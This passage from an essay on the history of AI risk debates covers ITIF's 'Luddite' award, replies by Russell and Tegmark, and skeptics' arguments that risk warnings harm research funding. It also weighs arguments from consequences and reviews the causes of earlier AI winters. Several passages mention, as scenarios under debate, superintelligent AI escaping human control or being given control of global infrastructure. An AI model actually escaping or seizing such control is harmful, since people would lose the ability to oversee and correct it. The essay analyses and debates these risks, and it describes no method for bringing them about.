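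Russell and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, replied three days after the nominations. Their article, *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (Russell and Tegmark, 2015), began by disputing the label. Thousands of AI researchers had signed the institute's January letter or its later letter against autonomous weapons, so ITIF was in effect calling a good part of the field Luddite. The label would also cover Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, pioneers of computing and control theory, because both had warned that superhuman machines could cause trouble for humanity. Russell and Tegmark wrote that "the word has lost its meaning" if Turing, Wiener, Gates and Musk were all Luddites.

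This is a good argument against the Luddite label, but it is weaker evidence that thousands of researchers shared Musk's fears, because the January letter was mild enough that Etzioni signed it too.

They then said the aim was to ensure that AI research continued by keeping AI beneficial, not to slow it down. They cited Musk's $10 million and another $15 million from Leverhulme, a British research charity. Atkinson could have accepted both figures, since he had predicted that money for controlling AI would survive.

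Their broader point about funding was harder for Atkinson to answer. Over two years of increasingly heated debate, investment in AI had been higher than ever before, and the billion dollars committed to OpenAI was "arguably the largest AI funding initiative in history". Musk, one of the supposed Luddites, was supplying a large share of it. So the warnings had not quickly scared funders away, though two years is a short time to judge by. Atkinson's argument was also mainly about legislators, who do not decide what private donors and companies spend. And he could have replied that funding would have grown faster without the warnings.

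Russell and Tegmark countered that research would slow if AI systems failed in ways that reduced public confidence. They cited the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010, when prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes. If they were right, safety research would protect the field's funding. Russell later made the same case with nuclear power in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a 2019 article for IEEE Spectrum. He blamed the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima for severely curtailing the industry. From 1991 to 2010, he wrote, the world added about a tenth as much nuclear capacity per year as it had just before Chernobyl. This is good evidence that accidents can hurt a technology, but it doesn't show that warnings are harmless, because people who have heard warnings may react more strongly to an accident.

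They objected to Atkinson's claim that the timing of superintelligence "should not be debatable". They replied that scientific questions are debatable by definition, and that surveys of AI researchers had produced estimates ranging from "never" to not very far off. Even if the danger was many decades away, they saw reason to start early because the hardest safety problems might take decades to solve.

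They were less fair about ITIF's attitude to safety research. They said ITIF considered research on long-term safety counterproductive, although Atkinson had said in June, on a panel with Russell, that safety work should be under way. Atkinson had encouraged the misreading, though, by contrasting money to "control" AI with money to "enable" it. They also said he appeared to suggest that researchers should hide risks to humanity to protect their funding, which raises the separate question of when researchers can legitimately consider the effects of speaking.

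In the dispute over autonomous weapons, by contrast, the campaigners did want to stop a technology. Atkinson argued that robots would spare soldiers' lives and might spare civilians too, if programmers could make them attack only known enemy combatants. Gizmodo, which otherwise accepted most of ITIF's list, doubted that machines could tell combatants from civilians. Russell and Tegmark compared the campaigners with the biologists and chemists who had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons, and whose fields had continued to flourish. ITIF's definition of a Luddite arguably fits the campaigners, but it would fit those biologists and chemists equally well, so calling the campaigners Luddites does little to show that they were wrong.

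### An objection to giving such awards at all

Another critic objected to the whole idea of the award. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, a February 2016 essay on the blog of a magazine for computer scientists, compared it with the Golden Fleece Awards. Senator William Proxmire gave these out from 1975 to 1988 to mock wasteful government spending, and he often targeted publicly funded research. Ed Catmull, a co-founder of the film studio Pixar, thought that fear of such public humiliation had discouraged people from taking the risks that discovery needs. ITIF said it was worried about support for research, but its award used a method that had a reputation for damaging that support.

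The essayist agreed with ITIF that some alarms were bogus, including those about vaccines and genetically modified food, but argued that an honest critic would point out the errors instead of insulting the people who raised the alarms. The essayist added that innovations can be bad, and that hardly anyone would use the word "Luddite" for supporters of the treaties on nuclear weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals.

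The essayist also suggested that ITIF may have been trying to please the few technology companies that provided most of its money. This is speculation, and it doesn't easily explain why ITIF criticized the founders of Microsoft and SpaceX. Even if true, it wouldn't show that Atkinson's prediction was wrong. The essayist thought the awards had so far attracted little attention. If so, they had probably done little harm to anyone's reputation.

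### Atkinson's longer case

Atkinson's *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths About the Future* (June 2016) set out to rebut five claims: that AI would destroy most jobs, make people stupid, end privacy, enable bias and abuse, and exterminate humanity. He answered the last claim by saying that people would be lucky to get a machine clever enough to make them a sandwich.

He gave several reasons. He said that computer chips were no longer improving as fast and that progress in AI outside deep learning was modest. He also argued that machines and human minds were completely different systems, so a machine with humanity's full intellectual capacity was very unlikely. If people did manage to build one, he thought it would stay under their control, because they would never build it unless it was largely safe.

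Deep learning kept improving, so the point about progress outside it mattered little. The last reason is the weakest because it assumes that developers can tell in advance whether a machine is safe, which Bostrom and Russell doubted. A company could mistakenly believe that its system was safe.

Atkinson still feared that policymakers would try to slow AI down, and he thought the alarming stories were close to becoming accepted truth. He wanted governments to assume that AI would be good and to deal with risks "if and when they arise". He also asked them for significantly more research funding, including for work to make AI safer, more secure and more transparent. These two recommendations are in tension, because safety research is most useful before anything goes wrong. In July, days before a White House discussion of AI, he repeated the five rebuttals in HuffPost's *5 Myths About The Future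 Of Artificial Intelligence*. This time he named Bostrom, Musk, Gates and Hawking.

### How closely did AI researchers agree with him?

Atkinson thanked six people for their input on the June report, including two well-known AI researchers, Rodney Brooks and Roger Schank. He also quoted Brooks on how people overestimate machines. This is the clearest link between ITIF and the skeptics in the field, though giving input does not necessarily mean endorsing the report, and Atkinson took responsibility for any errors.

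Atkinson and Brooks agreed most about the technology. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), Brooks argued that a malevolent AI would need intentions of its own and a deep understanding of people, and that nobody was close to building either. His company's robot vacuum cleaner, the Roomba, could not tell a human from any other obstacle. He thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years, and called such worry "pure fear mongering". Atkinson made much the same point when he said that AI systems are tools like shovels or tractors. But in that essay Brooks objected only that the worry wasted time, and said nothing about funding or regulation.

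Schank was just as dismissive of the danger, but he explained AI's past loss of funding differently from Atkinson. In *Machines That Think Are In The Movies*, Schank (2015) called it "just plain silly" to think that people needed to worry about thinking machines or regulate them. He recalled that serious funding for his own kind of AI, which tried to copy how humans think, had dried up after the 1980s. He blamed researchers and companies for promising too much from expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, and did not blame anyone for frightening the public.

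Michael Littman of Brown University was closer to Atkinson on the effects of fear. In January 2015 he called enslavement or destruction by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction" and said that people could not let fear "dominate the conversation or guide AI research". But he welcomed open discussion, according to *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* (Polhemus, 2015).

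Atkinson shared the skeptics' view of the technology, but his detailed prediction about legislators and funding was largely his own. Etzioni had also worried about funding, but more briefly. The clearest difference was that Atkinson used the label "Luddite" and most of the skeptical researchers did not. That same January, Soares's institute, MIRI, had praised Brooks for dispelling myths about AI. But in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), it also warned that people who spent their working days testing image-recognition algorithms might too easily stereotype Bostrom and Hawking as "naïve technophobes".

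Etzioni came nearest to using the label. Russell's 2019 article quotes him comparing the fear of killer robots to that of the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms at the start of the industrial era. Russell took this as calling Musk and Hawking Luddites, and replied that nobody calls nuclear engineers Luddites for pointing out that a fission reaction needs control. In the quoted passage, Etzioni uses neither the word nor their names, and he writes of "our fearful minds", as if everyone were prone to the mistake. But he made the same comparison as ITIF's Atkinson.

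## Were researchers disputing the truth of the warnings or their effects?

Most of the researchers who complained about risk warnings thought the warnings were both false and harmful. Most of the harm they predicted depended on the warnings being false, because they expected people to give up useful technology out of fear of a danger that didn't exist. Hardly anyone said publicly that researchers should keep quiet about a real danger.

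### Three claims that often came together

Critics of the warnings made three different claims:

- the warnings are false;
- they are harmful to voice, whether or not they are true;
- they are harmful because they are false.

If somebody proved that advanced AI was likely to escape human control, the first claim would be wrong. The third would also be wrong, because slowing research would then be a sensible precaution. The second could still be right, because a frightened public might reject harmless medical software along with the dangerous systems.

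Etzioni initially made only the first claim. In December 2014, he said the popular dystopian vision was wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy", according to the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He compared an AI that pursues its own purposes to a calculator that starts making its own calculations, and he pointed out that the programs of the day could not pass a fourth-grade science test. Weeks later, in Austin, he added that the warnings could set AI back, telling CIO's reporter that this would happen if people took them "literally and seriously". People ought to take a true warning that way, so he was making the third claim. Bresina, Chernova and Parker, in the same CIO article, disputed only the truth of the warnings.

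Brooks also made the third claim when he blamed mistaken predictions for needless fear. Kaplan made all three. He warned that a mistaken story could delay useful products, and he also wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI had "a public relations problem that may work against its own interests". A field can have that problem whether the danger is real or imaginary.

Atkinson's position was similar. ITIF's *5 Myths About Future AI* (2016), which introduced his HuffPost article, attributes the harm to policymakers believing myths, which is the third claim. His point that no legislator would want to be blamed for a technology that destroyed humanity fits the second claim, because a legislator could fear that blame whether or not the danger was real.

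Few people objected to the warnings' effects without also disputing their truth. One who did was a reviewer of one of Russell's books, who complained in Physics Today's *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype* that too many people were writing about superintelligence instead of more pressing problems such as unjust algorithms. That complaint could be correct even if superintelligence is dangerous.

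The clearest example of an objection to a warning's effects, rather than its truth, was made privately. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of objections to the warnings, mentions an earlier paper about people who might deliberately build a malevolent AI. Some senior researchers contacted the paper's authors because they were concerned about how it might affect AI's development and funding. Yampolskiy does not report that they found any mistake in it. He also does not name them or say how many there were, so this is evidence that some researchers objected to the effects of warnings, but not that the objection was common.

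### What bad effects can and cannot prove

An argument from consequences opposes stating or believing a claim because of the effects of doing so, not because the claim is false. The blogger Jeff Kaufman separated two versions in *Appeals to Consequences* (2019). One is to argue that X is false because X would have bad consequences. The other is to argue that people should avoid saying X because *saying* it would have bad consequences.

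The first version is a fallacy. Whether people can control a superintelligence depends on how the machine works and what its makers do, and a cut in research grants would not make the machine safer. The second version can be a good argument because it is about what to do, and people normally choose actions partly by their results.

The truth of a warning is easy to confuse with its effects. Rejecting a claim because accepting it would have bad effects is a fallacy. Garssen and van Eemeren argue in *And then you are left holding the baby* that people denounce this fallacy in clear cases but often miss it in real discussions, because it resembles a legitimate argument about what to do. "If we take this seriously, we will lose our funding" can sound like a reason to doubt the danger, but it is at most a reason to discuss the danger carefully.

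Kaufman was responding to Jessica Taylor, who objected to the second version as well. In her *Dialogue on Appeals to Consequences*, a character named Carter checks a charity's claim that it saves one puppy for every $553 it spends. He then has to defend sharing what he found against the objection that doing so might have bad effects. Taylor's worry applies to AI too. If people avoid discussing a danger because they expect the discussion to do harm, they may never find out whether the danger is real.

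But there are many choices between silence and a frightening headline. Someone who smells smoke in a crowded theater might tell an usher before shouting, because a stampede could hurt people. The risk of a stampede doesn't make a fire less likely, but it is a good reason to consider how, when and whom to tell. Etzioni objected to the remark about the demon partly on these grounds, as did Atkinson in his complaint about tone.

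People who issued warnings made such choices too. The organizers of the Puerto Rico meeting invited no reporters. Russell said in a 2020 conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, published by the Future of Life Institute, that he told journalists he would not talk to them if they illustrated the article with a Terminator. He said they always replied that someone else chose the pictures. He feared the reverse of what Atkinson did, that the pictures would lead readers to dismiss the subject as science fiction.

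### When silence would be the better choice

A simple calculation shows why the truth of the warnings matters so much even to someone who cares only about effects. A warning is worth giving if

p × f × L > q × C

where

- p is the chance of a catastrophe;
- f is the share of that chance that the warning removes;
- L is the loss if the catastrophe happens;
- q is the added chance of a harmful backlash;
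- C is the cost of that backlash.

The left side is the average loss the warning prevents, and the right side is the average damage it does. Suppose the warning removes a hundredth of the danger (f = 0.01) and adds a one-in-five chance of a backlash (q = 0.2). If p is 0.05, Soares's hypothetical five percent, L has to be more than 400 times C, because 0.2 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01) = 400. If p is 0.0001, L has to be more than 200,000 times C. These inputs are illustrations, and nobody has measured any of them.

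Pinker told Russell that traffic accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year. If a backlash delayed self-driving cars by a year, and the cars would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, C would be 125,000 lives. With p at 0.05, the warning is worthwhile if the catastrophe would kill more than 50 million people, as human extinction would. With p at 0.0001, the catastrophe would have to kill more than 25 billion, about three times the current world population. If it would kill 8 billion, the two sides are equal when p is about 1 in 3,200.

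So the case for silence depends heavily on how likely the danger is. It also depends on f, the share of the danger that a warning removes, which is probably the hardest number to estimate. If f were only one ten-thousandth, both thresholds would be a hundred times higher, and someone quite worried about AI might reasonably decide that another alarming speech was not worth giving.

The result also changes if L has no limit. Yampolskiy suggests that even the tiniest probability, multiplied by "the infinite value of the Universe", outweighs the skeptics' case. Pinker objected to this reasoning because it would justify spending any amount on any logically possible danger, including the evolution of toxic killer gerbils. Russell answered that people would want to discuss the gerbils if somebody were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year breeding them. Pinker is right that an infinite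 loss makes the calculation useless, since it would then justify a warning about everything. But Russell's reply is a good reason to set p much higher for AI than for gerbils.

The formula leaves out several things, perhaps most importantly trust. If the public learned that experts had hidden a risk to protect their funding, people might stop believing them about other risks and about AI's benefits. Russell compared silence about how AI could fail to the attitude of the Communist Party committee at Chernobyl, which he said "simply continued to assert that nothing bad was happening". Silence also risks the backlash it is supposed to prevent, because an accident that nobody had prepared for could cause one.

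The formula also treats p as fixed, although p depends partly on what people say. Russell told Pinker he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because people would probably get early warnings and would either find a way to make AI safe or put strong restrictions on it. His low estimate depended partly on people talking about the danger and acting on it, so using that estimate as a reason to keep quiet would undermine it.

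### If the researchers sincerely thought the danger was tiny

The calculation also provides the best defense of the researchers, because it shows that someone can consistently call a warning false and worry about its effects. Someone who honestly thinks p is tiny should expect alarming warnings to do more harm than good, and can say so without wanting to hide anything. Similarly, a doctor who considers a health scare baseless will still worry about patients who stop taking their medicine because of it.

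Several skeptics did think the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe was tiny, for reasons that had nothing to do with funding. Dubhashi and Lappin complained that much of the case for this existential risk seemed to rest on "mere logical possibility", which many other threats share. They contrasted AI with climate change and gene editing, where they thought scientists understood enough to assess the danger and prepare for it. Pinker argued that the usual scenarios require engineers foolish enough to give a machine a single goal and control of the whole planet's infrastructure without testing it first. Russell replied that even a thousand goals would leave out things people care about but wouldn't think to mention, such as the color of the sky.

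Etzioni's argument was weaker when he claimed in 2016 that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. He cited his own survey, but Dafoe and Russell pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that it had asked only when superintelligence would arrive. Etzioni treated the answer chosen by 67.5% of respondents, "more than 25 years", as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell had given that answer himself, and he was worried about the risk.

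Dafoe and Russell preferred a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, which Bostrom had cited. They reported that more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. This counts against Etzioni's claim that few experts saw a threat, but it does not show that leading researchers expected a catastrophe, because a bad outcome can be much milder than extinction.

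An expert can also be sincere and wrong. Dafoe and Russell gave the example of Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of his time, who in 1933 called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows the danger of keeping quiet about a risk because one's own estimate of it is low, since other people then have less chance to correct that estimate. It doesn't show that the AI skeptics are wrong.

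### Baum's two kinds of skepticism

The defense works only if the researchers were sincere. In 2018 Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, distinguished intellectual skepticism, which aims at a better understanding of the subject, from politicized skepticism, which is public doubt meant to achieve something else, such as protecting profits. His model for politicized skepticism was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s on encouraged doubt about the link between smoking and cancer to keep governments from regulating cigarettes.

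Baum defined politicized skepticism by its purpose, so it can still be correct. He took no position on whether superintelligence was dangerous, and he accepted that one statement could have both a political and an intellectual purpose.

He suggested that many researchers had learned from AI's past winters that superintelligence was much harder to build than people had expected, which is a reason to doubt the warnings. He also suggested that the winters had made researchers averse to attention to superintelligence, because new hype could lead to disappointment and another winter. That is a reason to want less talk about superintelligence whether or not the warnings are true. A researcher who had lived through a winter could easily have had both reasons, and might not have known which was stronger.

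Baum said he had found only hints of politicized skepticism. One was a 2018 essay in which the computer scientist Peter Bentley told readers not to fear AI but to marvel at the persistence of the specialists creating it. This is weak evidence, since anyone who sincerely admired those specialists might have written the same thing. Baum also noted that the skeptics were not running advertising campaigns and rarely attacked the people they disagreed with. Etzioni had quoted someone who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but apologized for it. With AI booming, researchers also had less reason to fear for their jobs.

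His institute's summary, *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 2018), is a little firmer than the paper. It says some AI researchers "appear to profess" skepticism to protect their field's reputation and funding. The paper's more cautious wording fits the evidence better.

The distinction is hard to apply to Etzioni. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set up Etzioni's institute partly to counter messages that AI could menace the human race, according to Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, so reassuring the public was part of Etzioni's job. He could have given the same interviews to improve public understanding by countering messages he believed were false, which would make his skepticism intellectual by Baum's definition, or mainly to protect AI from bad publicity, which would make it politicized.

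### Is "Keep it Quiet" a biased objection?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, was less cautious than Baum. He sorted objections to AI risk into six groups and classed one, which he called "Keep it Quiet", as biased. People who make this objection say that talk about AI risk may jeopardize research funding, bring on government regulation or cause another AI winter, so it is better not to discuss it in public. Yampolskiy answered most of the objections in his survey, but not this one.

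He had some grounds for calling it biased. He argued that people whose careers, funding and stock options depend on AI development continuing unobstructed will find it very hard to accept that AI may be unsafe, and that any ethics panel would flag their conflict of interest. The senior researchers who worried about the malevolent AI paper fit this description well.

However, "Keep it Quiet" includes the prediction that warnings will reduce research budgets, which anyone can test by looking at the budgets, whether or not the person who made it is biased. People with no grants to lose could make the same prediction. Researchers who depend on grants may also know better than most how funding agencies react to bad publicity. May's *Why Smart People Make Weak Arguments* discusses intellectuals who criticize today's AI, but its point that showing people have a motive for an argument does not refute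 it also applies here.

Yampolskiy's groups also have no obvious place for objections about effects. Another such objection, that talk of superintelligence may add to the public's misunderstanding of science, appears only in a list of objections he might analyze later. It would have been fairer to put both objections in their own group and mention the conflict of interest separately.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in a longer survey also called *AI Risk Skepticism*, were more restrained in one passage. They wrote that they could not "in good faith comment" on whether any skeptic had an ulterior motive, and suggested that readers consider motives on both sides. Yet in their introduction they promised to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics".

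### Russell on denial

Russell thought that much of the AI community was in denial. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he described three reactions from technical audiences. Some people deny that the problem is real. Others accept that it is but argue against trying to solve it, for instance by saying of such problems that "it's best not to mention them at all". The rest propose an instant solution. Only the second reaction includes an argument for silence, and most of Russell's examples belong to the first or the third. So on his account, researchers were mainly disputing the truth of the warnings, often with poor arguments.

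Russell was most surprised by the Stanford panel's statement in its 2016 report that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". He wrote in his 2019 article that he had never before seen serious AI researchers publicly take that view, and that the panel had given no evidence for it. He likened it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. Elsewhere he compared such researchers to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and assures the passengers that the bus will run out of gas first.

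He suspected that the main reason was "tribalism", an instinct to defend AI against what looked like attacks on it. He found this odd because the panel was defending AI by saying that it would never fully succeed. His explanation is plausible, but he inferred the motive from the lack of an argument, which could also have resulted from a carelessly worded sentence.

In *Diary of a Doomer*, a 2026 memoir, an AI researcher who had worried about extinction since the early years of the deep learning boom recalls often raising it with colleagues in private. Most of them thought that real AI was too far off or that the subject was a distraction, and many just seemed uninterested. The writer also suspects that some leaders of deep learning did not want to spoil their new success by considering its dangers. But the memoir does not describe colleagues urging silence to protect their grants. It is one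 person's recollection, years later, though the writer is unlikely to be protecting the skeptics.

The two sides were also closer on policy than their language suggested. Russell ended his book's chapter on the debate with a joke that Scott Alexander repeats in *Book Review*. In it, skeptics and believers both say that a couple of bright people should start on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research, but they say these things in a different order. If that was roughly true, much of their practical disagreement was about how to talk to the public.

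### The motives of those who warned

Questions about the skeptics' motives apply equally to the people who warned. ITIF attributed the warnings to "fear of technology, opportunism, or ignorance". Etzioni was milder when an interviewer asked why so many respected people were warning about AI. He said it was hard to speculate about what motivated Hawking or Musk, then offered a guess, according to Boing Boing's *Artificial intelligence won't destroy the human race anytime soon* (2016).

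People can benefit from warning about AI risk. Alarming books sell, and AI safety researchers need grants too, so Yampolskiy's test for a conflict of interest would also find one in his own case. Baum pointed out that companies might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their environmental work. *Diary of a Doomer* rejects the idea that the fear of extinction is a corporate scam, because people were working on AI safety before today's leading AI companies existed. That is good evidence that these companies didn't invent the fear, but it doesn't rule out that some later found it useful.

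*The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, published in Tech Policy Press, calls the evidence for a coming superintelligence flimsy but says that the AI risk community "is not full of cynics and frauds". The researchers who called the warnings harmful were probably not cynics or frauds either. If Musk had hoped to gain from his warning, or Etzioni had replied to protect his institute's budget, that would be a good reason to check their evidence more carefully, but it would not make either of them wrong.

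## What caused the earlier AI winters, and did risk warnings bring another?

Funders cut their support for AI several times between the 1960s and the early 1990s, mainly because researchers and companies had promised more than they could deliver. Politics and tight budgets made some of the cuts worse, but there is no good evidence that fear of AI did. By December 2026, more than a decade after Musk's and Hawking's warnings, there had been no new AI winter. The researchers' worry does have some historical support, though, because a frightening forecast about Japan helped inflate the boom that ended in the late 1980s.

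### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

During the Cold War, American officials wanted computers to translate Russian documents. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated 49 carefully chosen Russian sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words, and newspapers wrote about a robot brain. The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency then paid for about a decade of research. In April 1964 the three agencies' joint group on language processing appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to examine the field.

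The committee reported in November 1966. According to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), it decided that only practical benefits could justify the spending, and found few. There was no shortage of human translators, since one government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The Air Force's machine translation system took 109 days to process a document, mostly because people had to correct the output and prepare it for publication. Outside contractors took at least 65 days. "There is no emergency in the field of translation," the committee wrote, and it saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation.

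The committee put the government's spending at $20 million, a figure that writers still repeat. Hutchins thought the amount spent on machine translation research in the United States was closer to $12 million or $13 million, because much of the rest probably went on computer equipment and other work. He also thought the committee was unfair to compare the 1954 demonstration, which worked only on selected sentences, with later systems that had to translate unprepared text. But he agreed that the translations were poor.

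Substantial American funding for machine translation stopped for about 20 years, but the 1966 ALPAC report was only partly responsible. Georgetown's project had received no money since 1963, and a project at the University of Texas continued until 1975.

### Lighthill and the British cuts

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician from outside the field, to survey AI. He finished in July 1972 after about two months of work. The council published his survey the next year with comments from other scientists (*Lighthill Report*, Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

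Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He saw some respectable results in advanced automation and in computer models of the brain and nervous system. He was much harsher about the work that was supposed to connect them, which he called "building robots". It included programs that solved puzzles or stacked blocks on an imaginary table. He wrote that no discoveries in any part of AI had produced "the major impact that was then promised".

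His main technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion. When a program searches for a solution by trying combinations of steps, the number of combinations multiplies with each added step. With 10 possible moves at every step, a 5-step plan has 100,000 variants and a 10-step plan has 10 billion. Methods that worked on toy problems therefore failed on realistic ones, and faster computers hardly helped. Programs did better when people gave them detailed knowledge about one subject, but that undermined the hope of a general method.

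The council may have wanted a critical report. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council steered Lighthill at the outset, though his survey was supposed to be independent. Agar also traced Lighthill's criticism to his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. The Royal Society (2025) mentions the council's worries about cost. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important AI center in the country.

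British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. The government returned to it on a large scale in 1983 with the £350 million Alvey program for computing research.

### The Pentagon's money in the 1970s

American AI depended heavily on the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the Department of Defense. In the 1960s, ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Stanford, without competitive reviews or demands for particular results.

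Congress made this harder to continue by restricting military funding of research with no clear military purpose from 1969, and by applying such a rule to DARPA (formerly ARPA) in 1973. Haigh attributes the 1973 law to a concern, dating from the Vietnam War, that the military was gaining too much power over university research. So fear of the Pentagon's influence, rather than fear of AI, contributed to this cut.

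Disappointment contributed too. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that researchers had promised DARPA too much, delivered less, and then felt they had to promise even more in the next proposal. In 1974 DARPA canceled a $3 million-a-year contract for speech recognition research at Carnegie Mellon University. DARPA officials had expected a system that would take a pilot's spoken commands, but the program understood English only when the words were in a particular order. But Ron Ohlander, a DARPA official who had not been there at the time, later said he had heard that the agency cut the speech program to pay for newer projects. He also said that most of DARPA's AI program had survived.

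It is debatable whether the 1970s were an AI winter. Haigh argues that they were not, because the field kept growing outside a few famous laboratories. Membership of the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, supposedly the worst years. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common in English books. Membership figures are weak evidence about grants, and a laboratory that lost a large contract certainly suffered. But if a winter requires a sharp fall in both funding and interest, the American evidence supports at most the fall in funding.

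### The boom of the 1980s

AI's next boom came from rule-based expert systems. The best known, XCON, used 480 rules in its first version to work out which parts a customer's computer order needed. Digital Equipment Corporation, which made the computers, said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1985, companies around the world were spending over $1 billion a year on AI.

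Governments joined in, partly because they feared Japan, which had announced an ambitious project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that people could talk to. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who helped invent expert systems and co-founded three companies, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. He said only massive public investment in expert systems could prevent this. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also by Haigh, calls his campaign hugely successful. In 1983 DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. DARPA promised Congress that the program would have direct military uses, including a self-driving vehicle.

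### "The Dark Ages of AI"

Some researchers expected trouble. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) transcribes a session at AAAI's 1984 conference in which six people discussed whether the boom would end badly.

Drew McDermott of Yale opened by describing a worst case five years away. The military's vehicles might fail to move, Japan might abandon its project, every startup might go bankrupt, and the backlash might be so bad that "you can't get money for anything connected with AI". Some people were already calling this an "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that scientists thought might follow a nuclear war. McDermott thought even a milder version was unlikely, but he wanted researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public.

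Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried and had a clearer idea of how an AI winter would happen. Large companies were setting up AI groups whose members had little training in AI. When these groups produced less than expected, the companies' presidents would complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense, and the government would lose interest. He called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant", and he did not think the general public's beliefs mattered much either. Schank also admitted to overpromising. A colleague had warned him about it some ten years earlier, and Schank had answered that he could do it all in ten years, but he had not done so.

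Ohlander, representing DARPA, expected some companies to fail but thought government funding would probably grow. He put the chances of another cut like the one to speech research at "nil". The computer scientist B. Chandrasekaran hoped for an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink a little instead of bursting.

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, the creator of XCON and a different McDermott, doubted that disappointed people would withdraw their support. He said that customers with a science-fiction view of computers became quite cautious when he asked what a program could do in their own work. He thought they would still be pleased if they got something useful but less impressive than they had hoped for. He was wrong about the security of funding, but his observation about customers matters for the later argument about risk warnings, because people can have extravagant ideas about machines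 in general without basing a purchase on them.

The science journalist Mitch Waldrop was the only panelist to say much about fear. He had just attended a seminar on AI for the general public and was struck by people's "exaggerated fears", which he described as the flip side of exaggerated expectations. People worried about losing their privacy, their jobs and control over their own lives. Waldrop did not consider these fears groundless, and he told researchers to stop dismissing them and take a position on them. He did not predict that AI would lose its funding because of them.

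### The bust

The market for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run the programming language that most American AI researchers preferred, collapsed in 1987. Ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems had become powerful enough to do the same work for less. An industry worth about half a billion dollars largely disappeared within a year, and most Lisp machine makers had failed by the early 1990s.

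Expert systems lasted longer but proved expensive to keep up to date. Companies that had bought the software to replace experts had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 Digital Equipment Corporation had 59 technical staff maintaining its own systems, which few other companies could afford. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold academic ideas and became products at about the same time, but customers could use relational databases profitably, and Oracle, which sold them, became one of the world's most successful businesses.

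DARPA gave up its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. Budget cuts under President Reagan and disappointing results outside speech recognition contributed to the retreat. *Computer technology*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, says that after about 1990 a program for supercomputers and networks absorbed what remained of the Strategic Computing Initiative. The reviewer thought it would be misleading to call the initiative a failure, and the vehicle project did lay some of the groundwork for later self-driving cars.

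This downturn was a winter by almost any definition, at least in the United States and Britain. By 2010 English-language books mentioned AI less than a third as often as they had at the peak. But in South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### Did fear of AI play any part?

The funders gave ordinary reasons for these cuts, such as cost, poor results and a lack of military use. They could have had other, unstated reasons, but the timing also counts against fear as a cause. In the early 1960s many Americans worried about "cybernation", the takeover of human work by computers and automatic machines. A group of activists and scholars petitioned President Johnson about it in 1964, and he set up a national commission later that year. ARPA was funding AI generously at the time. Technology's Stories, a history magazine, dates the decline of these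 fears to the late 1960s, when it became clear that AI's pioneers could not keep their promises. ARPA began its cuts only after the fears had declined.

So fear and funding rose and fell together, probably because both depended on people believing that AI would soon work. This counts against the theory that fear drives funders away. It fits better with the theory that warnings add to hype, since people who feared the machines had accepted the same promises as the funders.

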